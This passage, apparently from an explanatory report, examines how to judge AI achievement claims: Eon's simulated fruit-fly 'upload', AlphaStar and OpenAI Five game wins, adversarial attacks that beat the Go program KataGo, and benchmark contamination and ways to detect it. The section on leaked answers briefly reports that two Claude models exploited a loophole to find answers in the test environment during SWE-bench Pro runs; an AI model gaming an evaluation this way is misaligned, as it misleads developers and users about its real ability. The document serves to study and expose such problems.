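3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. Two named DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, another group starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

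All of these outputs except MN9 are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the commands into steps. FlyWire doesn't include the cord, so Eon used controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk. It set by hand how strongly each descending neuron would affect the controllers. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

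The model brain therefore influences when the fly walks and where it turns, while the controllers produce the walking movements. Vision has even less influence. Eon added a separate model of the fly's visual system, built by Lappalainen and colleagues, but called its effect on the brain model "decorative" because it barely changed the fly's behaviour. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering dots in the video showed activity in this visual model. If so, viewers were mostly watching simulated neurons that had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

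### Objections and Eon's replies

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, hopes human uploading will work one day, but in a statement on X he called Eon's video misleading and accused the company of courting naive investors. He wrote that in a real fly upload, all 100,000-plus neurons would have to show the same activity as in a living fly doing the same things. Researchers would first have to measure the behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, which he expected to take years and possibly decades. Researchers could test a system against Hayworth's standard, but nothing published about Eon's system can settle what the company's motives were.

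The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, focused on the body. A controller that can already walk will turn almost any signal into fly-like behavior, so it hides errors in the brain model. The arena also gave the fly only one sensible thing to do at a time. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) that would produce much the same video. This objection is hard to answer, and it doesn't depend on the details of Eon's controllers, which the foundation calls "hard-coded" although they were partly learned.

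Some of the criticism went too far. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026) that Eon's work lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model includes predicted neurotransmitters and uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for connection strength, but it lacks measurements of that strength. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that "the fly does not fly" and asked for a comparison with real behaviour on clearly defined metrics.

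People at Eon did not agree on what to call the simulated fly. Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the claim and thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense". When the reporter put the experts' criticisms to him, he conceded that it was not a perfect replica and said that there were "different levels" of upload. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

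Andregg has a point, since models of a brain can be more or less faithful. But Preserving Hope replies that by this reasoning the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. And nobody can check whether a system has reached a level that hasn't been defined. Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

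Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington posted an experiment that gave a concrete example of the critics' argument. Eon had approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill in 2025 about working together, but they did not collaborate. They had begun their own project in December, before the announcement, and the journal eLife published the work with reviews in August 2026.

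Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a simulated fly the brain of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They set the brain's connection strengths from the worm's connectome and kept them fixed. The fly had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. The team mixed these readings at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally handles touch or smell.

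At the other end, the team put an artificial neural network that read the activity of the worm's motor neurons, compressed it into 16 numbers, and converted these into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. This network was the only part of the system that learned. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the movements it tried came closer to the recorded joint movements of real walking flies.

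The fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But the worm's nervous system is not a plausible model of a fly's, because a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

It works because the worm's brain needs to do very little. As the legs move, their sensors send rhythmic signals to the 302 neurons, which turn them into many other rhythmic signals with different shapes and timings. The trained network only has to combine these signals to move the legs correctly. Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons would work equally well.

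Bayes' rule shows what this means for a claim like Eon's:

odds that the brain model is right, given that the fly walks = earlier odds × P(walks if right) / P(walks if wrong)

If training can make a fly walk with either brain, the fraction is close to 1, and the walking barely changes the odds. Shiu's sugar test was much more informative. MN9 fired every time with the real weights and one time in 100 with shuffled ones, a ratio of about 100. Even this result only favours the real weights over random ones, which are a weak alternative, and can't show that each weight is correct.

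In public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, the reviewers broadly accepted its warning, and eLife assessed the evidence for its basic claim as "solid". But one reviewer objected that the team never ran the comparison its explanation depends on, and suggested shuffling the connections in the worm's connectome, or replacing it with a random network or some other simple system. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a biologically real rhythm that helped the fly walk. A third asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if they had not known from the start that the brain was wrong.

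The missing controls weaken the explanation more than the conclusion. Whatever the worm's wiring contributed, one walking fly with a worm's brain is enough to show that walking does not establish a correct brain model. But walking is rhythmic and repetitive, which limits how far the result generalizes. The third reviewer suspects that it would be harder to make the worm's brain navigate by sight.

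Another team had already run such controls on the fly's own connectome. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained four networks to control a simulated fly and measured how far the fly strayed from the intended direction under each one.

| Network | Error walking straight, 2 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
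|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial neural network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Random connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The real wiring helped, especially in turns, but walking straight did not require it. The connectome's lead also calls for caution because Jin and colleagues treated glutamate, the transmitter used by about a quarter of the fly's neurons, as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. When Shiu's team tried the excitatory version, their model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and its false alarms in the proboscis screen rose from 1% to 16%. So the model that walked best in the table probably has the wrong sign on a large share of its neurons, although its walking after training did not reveal this.

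### How far the experiment applies to Eon

One reviewer of the sphinx paper says that Brunton's team had to argue against "an undefined target", because Eon had released no paper or code with its claim. The basic method is also in dispute. The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, and Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said there that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon says instead that the walking controllers had learned by imitation and that people set the links between brain and body by hand.

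The sphinx's trained network can use almost any activity in the worm's motor neurons, whereas Eon's program, if Eon's account is right, reads a few neurons whose roles biologists had established in real flies. A scrambled brain would probably not activate the grooming neurons when dust landed on the antennae, just as shuffled weights almost never activated MN9. The link from dust to grooming, or from sugar to feeding, is therefore some evidence for the wiring, although the 2024 model had already shown both links without a body.

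The fly's walking is no better evidence than the sphinx's, because the controllers produce it. The fly's route to the banana falls between these cases, since it depends on both the brain model and the hand-set links. Eon could find out how much the brain model contributes by shuffling the connectome and rerunning the demonstration. Outsiders would need the code to do this.

### Tests for an emulation claim

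A wiring control should change only the wiring, so the shuffled brain needs the same body, the same controllers and as much training or hand-tuning as the real one. Otherwise the real one may do better because someone spent more time on it. Several kinds of shuffle are useful, but rearranging connections while keeping the number of connections each neuron has, as Jin and colleagues did, is a stricter test than connecting neurons at random. For Eon's demonstration, the comparison should also include the three-line script. If the script finds the banana as reliably as the connectome does, the emulation needs to be tested on a different task.

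An emulation should also predict activity inside the brain, which a controller cannot supply. In the fly, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a grooming neuron, aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from live flies confirmed this, although judging by synapse counts alone, both should activate it. The fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns, could provide another test. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any animal, so Hayworth's full standard is out of reach for now, but partial recordings can still prove a model wrong.

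Silencing neurons tests whether the model produces its behaviour in the same way as the animal. Shiu's team predicted that silencing any of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and was right about five. The team predicted no such effect for five other neurons and was right about four. Silencing DNa02 in Eon's fly would change its steering just because Eon made that neuron a steering control, so a useful test would silence neurons further upstream.

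Last, the model must reproduce behaviour that nobody used to build or tune it, the equivalent of a held-out test set. Eon's brain model already activates escape neurons when an object looms towards the fly, but in March the company had not connected them to the body. If Eon connected them and the simulated fly fled at the right moments without further tuning, that would count in the model's favour. Hunger would be a harder test, because a real fly's response to sugar depends on how recently it has eaten and the model has no internal state for hunger. Andregg himself says the model can't form long-term memories either, so it would fail any test of lasting learning.

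Better maps make some of these tests easier. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a connectome of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons, including the nerve cord that Eon had to do without. A team could now send the brain's commands through the fly's own wiring for movement. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations of the new connectome playing video games, but Mineault found that most of those whose code he could locate did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible trained layer made the connectome "beside the point". One hobbyist, whose fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had overtrained on a single track and could not play the others.

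## Game victories: whether human and machine played under the same conditions

A game has fixed rules and a winner, so a claim to have beaten human players should be easier to check than a claim to have uploaded a fly. People usually dispute why the machine won rather than the score. Companies tend to present a victory as evidence of better strategy, but it is good evidence only if the two sides were roughly equal in everything else that affects the result.

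In a video game, many conditions can differ between human and machine. A player who sees the whole map has an advantage over one who sees a single screen of it, and clicking fast or never missing a click also helps. The organisers may have removed parts of the game that the machine can't handle, or one side may have had far more time to study the other. Short matches also prove little. If two teams are evenly matched, a given team wins 2–0 a quarter of the time and 5–0 about 3% of the time.

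### AlphaStar's ten wins

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Each player picks one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the first AI to defeat a top professional player. The program had learned by imitating recorded human games and then playing against a league of its own variants, each for up to 200 years of game time. The previous December, it had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), 5–0 each, supposedly "without any game restrictions".

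All ten games were played on one map with Protoss on both sides, although TLO normally plays Zerg. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, pointed out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) that the professionals also faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game. A weakness that MaNa spotted in the first game might be gone in the second.

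Most of the argument was about speed, which players measure in actions per minute (APM). According to DeepMind, AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

An average can't support that conclusion, because speed matters far more in a fight than in the quiet minutes before it:

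average APM = (fighting APM × fighting time + other APM × other time) / total time

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 390, but a player with a lower average can still be faster in a fight. Suppose a game lasts ten minutes, one of them spent fighting, with an invented split of actions between the minutes. If AlphaStar made 600 actions in the fighting minute and 241 in each of the others, it would average (600 + 9 × 241) / 10, or about 277. If MaNa made 300 in the fighting minute and 400 in each of the others, he would average 390 but have half AlphaStar's speed in the fight.

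The recorded games show a similar pattern. In the second game against MaNa, Korzekwa found that MaNa had the higher five-second peak, 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early, while repeatedly switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between human professionals. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, and he could not confirm that anyone had passed 450 once repeated and non-combat commands were excluded. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and over 500 on six, without a misplaced click. He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed. He acknowledged that he had judged by eye which moments counted as combat, was no expert at the game,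 and had used software that could misplace events by a few seconds.

Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. DeepMind thus conceded most of the critics' point about the averages but did not change its conclusion.

Replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong, a former semi-professional player called the debate over actions per minute misguided, arguing that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that AlphaStar's speed made its victory unfair, but it doesn't support DeepMind's claim that speed had not decided the outcome.

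### The whole map and the eleventh game

Human players see one screen of the map at a time and must keep moving the camera. AlphaStar played the ten December games without a camera. It received a list of every unit the rules allowed it to see, anywhere on the map, and gave orders by coordinates instead of with a mouse. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar still switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. DeepMind also trained a version with a camera, which came close to the original's rating on an internal leaderboard. But that leaderboard measured AlphaStar against other versions of itself, so the rating is weak evidence of how the camera version would do against a person.

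The camera version played MaNa live on the day of the announcement and lost. MaNa had found a manoeuvre that AlphaStar kept answering badly. The camera was not the only change since the earlier games, so the loss does not prove that the whole-map view had won them. The new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. By Korzekwa's count, agents with that little training lost to those December agents 94% of the time in DeepMind's league. MaNa had also already played five games against AlphaStar. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most, though he could not rule out that every version had the same weakness.

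### The Grandmaster version

DeepMind then tightened the conditions and moved to the game's public servers. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a version that saw the map through the in-game camera, could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. Its opponents had agreed that they might meet an AI but didn't know when. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race.

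| | December 2018 | Final version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map | Camera, with exceptions |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 per five seconds |
| Races and maps | Protoss, one map | All three, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Highly ranked players online |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

The win count comes from Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The paper's rating formula gives a better idea of what it means. It puts the chance that a player rated r beats one rated rᵢ at about

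P(win) = Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, and the paper estimates TLO's at 6,334. The formula then gives AlphaStar a 46%, 31% or 19% chance of beating TLO, depending on its race. So the restricted version would have been the underdog against a professional whom its predecessor had beaten 5–0. The new limits can't take all the credit for that, since TLO had played the earlier match with an unfamiliar race and the new agents had a harder game to learn.

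The limit on actions was looser than it sounds. DeepMind explained in a footnote to its second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) that one agent action can count as up to three in the game's own APM figure. Twenty-two actions in five seconds could therefore register as 22 × 3 × 12, or 792 APM, and the rule allowed the agent to use them all in the first second. In practice, AlphaStar seems to have been much slower. In the online games Korzekwa looked at, it peaked at about 380 APM, and that peak did not occur in combat.

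Ruo-Ze Liu, who built a small reproduction of AlphaStar and studied 90 of its games, argued in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021) that actions per minute (APM) was the wrong thing to limit. At one moment in one game, the human was making 461 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 221, but only 48 of the human's were effective, compared with all of AlphaStar's. Across the Protoss games, the humans averaged more actions per minute (247 to 200), but AlphaStar averaged more effective ones (182 to 154). After also excluding camera movements, Liu estimated that AlphaStar issued 58% more useful commands than the humans.

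Liu also called the camera "fake", because AlphaStar could still select its own units outside it. The paper discloses this and says that the agent didn't seem to exploit it. The project's co-leader, Oriol Vinyals, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar "can't do actions outside of its camera view" (*We spoke to Google about their AI that can play*), but according to the paper, that restriction covered only certain actions, such as placing buildings.

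TLO, the professional player who approved the conditions, had joined the project and is an author of the paper, so his view that the matches felt fair is informed but isn't an outside check. The October claim still holds up much better than the January one, because DeepMind published the limits, released the games and said "Grandmaster level" instead of crediting superior strategy. The computer scientist Dave Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft AI yet and "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", and nothing in the paper contradicts him.

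In the anonymous games, few opponents could study AlphaStar and try again, and Vinyals and colleagues say they did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. After about 50 games, however, players worked out which three accounts it was using, and DeepMind then stopped that round of testing.

### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI did let people try again against OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) called this superhuman performance on a difficult task.

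OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and could not use items that let them control several units at once. Hand-written scripts controlled what Five bought. Five also received all the visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it. Its reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the roughly 250 typical of people.

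The small pool of heroes probably mattered most. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, and 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. OG's players had spent their careers preparing for the full game, while Five had spent the equivalent of 45,000 years on a small part of it. OpenAI (2019) had trained Five with up to 25 heroes, but before the match its play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players, which is good for an amateur but far below OG's level.

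Earlier matches also suggest that the choice of heroes matters a lot. OpenAI (2018) reported that in August 2018 Five won two games against a team of very strong players and lost the third, in which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its games against top players at the game's world championship. A third party had chosen the heroes there, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), but the opponents were also much better and the rules closer to normal. OpenAI attributed Five's improvement by April to eight times as much training.

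After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, partly to find out whether people could learn to beat it reliably. Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins, but excluding them lowers the rate only to 99.0%.

The 42 losses are more useful for judging whether Five had a weakness. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and one won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Three others won three in a row. OpenAI had switched off Five's learning, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. The best team's ten wins are very unlikely to be luck, since Five lost 0.6% of its games, but it is hard to judge how reliable the team's method was without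 knowing how many games it lost.

### Go programs and worst-case strength

A win rate of 99.4% describes average strength, which depends on who turns up to play. Worst-case strength is the result against the most damaging opponent. If W(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, and p(o) is how often it meets that opponent, then

average strength = Σ p(o) × W(o)

worst-case strength = the smallest W(o)

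A program can have a very high average win rate and still do terribly against a particular opponent. If it beats everyone except one opponent in a thousand, who has a trick that works 97% of the time, it still wins 99.9% of its games.

The best example is Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by filling every empty point next to them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs became stronger still. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could also query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position.

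The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, under a scoring rule that most human players would consider a technicality, and it worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. The second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

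The Go program KataGo and the program trained to attack it played under very unequal conditions. The attacker had access to KataGo's network and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's whole training, while KataGo couldn't adapt. The aim was to show that a weakness existed, and one successful attacker is enough to show that. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, then learned the method from the game records. Without computer help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

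KataGo's developer, David Wu, confirmed the flaw and suggested a cause in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the work. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points of the board, so it probably counts a group's empty points by adding them up along the chain of stones. In a closed ring, it can count the same points more than once, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu noted that breaking the ring removes the error, even when the surrounding position stays much the same. He estimated that large rings of this kind matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training had rarely penalised the mistake.

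Other commenters objected to the post's original wording, which had described Go as no longer "solved". One said that humans were only carrying out a strategy a computer had found at great expense. The post's author answered that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with the win. Another objection was that the attacker beat two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. The researchers replied that a player who loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against such programs, and that Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand.

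Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The improved version easily beat the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against it. The attacker needed only a small change, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as moving the ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and added two of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. In each case a newly trained attacker got through:

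| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The transformer result is evidence against KataGo's type of network being the whole cause, although a different network could have the same flaw for a different reason. Tseng and colleagues suspect the practice of training a program only against itself. Their defences did make attacks harder, and any one known attack was easy to stop. The flaw doesn't make KataGo weaker than people at ordinary Go. "Superhuman" still accurately describes its average strength, but it doesn't mean that no human can win.

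### Language models and Pokémon

General-purpose language models have since started finishing commercial video games, and the main question about these wins is how much the harness, the software connecting the model to the game, contributes. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a 1990s role-playing game about exploring a world and training creatures to fight. Google's chief executive celebrated the result, but an independent engineer, Joel Z, had built the harness. It read the game's memory, listed in text for the model which squares it could walk on, kept a map of visited places, and let the model call on specially prompted copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Joel Z also kept changing the software during the run. He openly described this help and asked people not to treat the run as a benchmark.

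Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned only three of the game's eight badges when the company announced it in February 2025, but its harness was different and gave it less help with navigation, so the two results don't show which model played better. A more useful comparison is between two OpenAI models on one developer's harness, where o3 took about 18,000 steps to finish Pokémon Red and GPT-5 took about 6,500 in August 2025.

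Speed matters much less in Pokémon than in StarCraft, because the game mostly pauses until the player presses a button. Preparation is a bigger problem, because the models were almost certainly trained on some of the many complete walkthroughs online. This is one reason ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, uses small games that its makers invented for the test.

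## Test questions that the model had already seen

Developers collect training data from the web, where most benchmarks are available, so the data can contain a test's answers. A model may get a question right by working out the answer or by remembering it, and the score doesn't show which.

### How the answers get in

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers as files, and the programs that gather training text pick up those files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes: blog posts and teaching materials discuss the questions, developers train on collections of practice questions that resemble the test, and some deliberately include the test in the training data to climb a leaderboard.

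Training data can contain a test question's content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text that matched test questions in content but not in wording. One question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. Olmo's data contained a solution to the same task with different variable names and a different method. The researchers found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, though, so it would be hard to collect a lot of code without including it.

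Copies of test questions can also enter training through reinforcement learning, when a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Olmo 3's practice problems included word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. They had filtered their data for test questions. Outsiders could find the error only because the data was public, and the developers have since fixed it.

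Finally, a model with a search engine can find leaked answers during the test instead of working them out. BrowseComp is a benchmark of obscure questions that a model has to research online. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview that some BrowseComp answers had leaked onto the web and were hard to identify. Coding agents can also find answers in the test environment. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), two Claude models did so in over 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs that the company Datacurve reviewed.

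### How much a leak can add

If a share c of the test has leaked, then

observed score = c × score on seen items + (1 − c) × score on unseen items

We can't work out how much a model's score rose just from proof that it saw some of the test. If a model has seen 30% of the questions, and gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, its score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60, or 70.5%. The leak has added 10.5 points, which is 30% of the 35-point gap between seen and unseen questions. If the model could have scored 93% on unseen questions, the same leak would have added only 0.6 points.

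Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp allow a rough estimate of how much memorisation raised Mythos Preview's score. Without search tools or extended reasoning, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, but some of those answers came from long written deductions rather than memorisation. Among short responses only, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. If the model had memorised 15.1% of the answers and got them all right, its reported score of 86.9% implies 84.6% on the remaining questions. Memorisation would then have added about 2.3 points. This is a small part of the score, but Mythos Preview led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points. The estimate leaves out any answers that the model found online during the test.

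### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct method is to search the training data for passages that also appear in the test. OpenAI searched for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4, and for 13 shared words in a row when it checked GPT-3 earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these and several other published filters on the reworded equivalents of test questions they had found. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Text matching can also flag questions the model hasn't seen, for example when a reading test uses Wikipedia passages and the training data includes those passages but not the questions. Because the method requires the training data, the public can't check the developer's result for most commercial models.

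Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to do without the training data. Their test needs only the probability that the model assigns to a given piece of text. A benchmark file lists its questions in some order, and if that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. The tester computes the probability of the whole list in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and computes the probability of each shuffled list. If k of the shuffled lists are more probable than the published one, then

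p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the tester makes 100 shuffles and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then p = 1/101, or about 0.01, so an uncontaminated model would give such a result about once in 100 tests. If 30 of the shuffled lists had been more probable, p would be 31/101, or 0.31, which is no evidence of a leak. With m shuffles, p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take a very large number of shuffles. The researchers therefore built a faster version, which divides the test into blocks, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and combines the results.

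To see how sensitive the method was, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on text into which they had inserted ten test sets. They detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times but none of the three inserted once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then tried the method on four public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of word-for-word copies. The strongest result, for the French model Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, had a p-value of 0.001. The researchers warned against reading much into it, because a low value can occur by chance among about 30 comparisons. The method can't detect paraphrased questions or a leak in which the questions were in a different order. It also can't be used if a company doesn't let users see the model's probabilities.

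A simpler method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops. Anyone who can send questions to the model can do this. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used this method on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The team, from the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

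A lower score on the new questions suggests that a model had already seen the old ones only if the new ones are no harder, so the team worked to match their difficulty. The writers had to produce problems with a set number of steps, and the team discarded some problems so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8k. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

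Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to resemble GSM8k, than on the original. The drop appeared across almost all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, and models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models did well because they can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, not because their makers filtered the data better. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

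New questions are expensive to write, and models can be trained on them once they become public. Zhang and colleagues therefore withheld GSM1k, much as Epoch AI withholds some questions in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so the team also set aside a few problems that it never sent to anyone, in case the others leaked.

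An easier approach is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the date when its training data ends. This requires the developer to report the date honestly, and it assumes that old and new questions are equally hard. Comparing different models this way is even less reliable. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it with 12 models and 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, but for nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough that it certainly hadn't seen the questions. In a larger collection of 69 models, the few that hadn't seen them were old and weak, so the effect of seeing the questions was hard to separate from general progress. For GSM8k, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

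The last method, which needs only ordinary access to the model, is to ask it to recite the test. A long exact quotation is very hard to explain unless the model had seen the text. A failure to recite is little evidence that it hadn't, because a model can benefit from text that it can't repeat word for word. The person asking may also give away the answer in the prompt, or the answer may be so obvious that a good model would produce it anyway. Both of these problems matter in the best-known audit of this kind.

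### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code as it was at the time. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The following year, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the problems, and selected 500 of the sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks". Companies nevertheless routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models.

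In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on popular projects outside SWE-bench. Models also did worse on newer reports from the 12 projects in SWE-bench. A model can reach 53% using the bug report and general knowledge of well-known software, so only the 23-point difference suggests memory of the benchmark, and some of that may come from the choice of projects.

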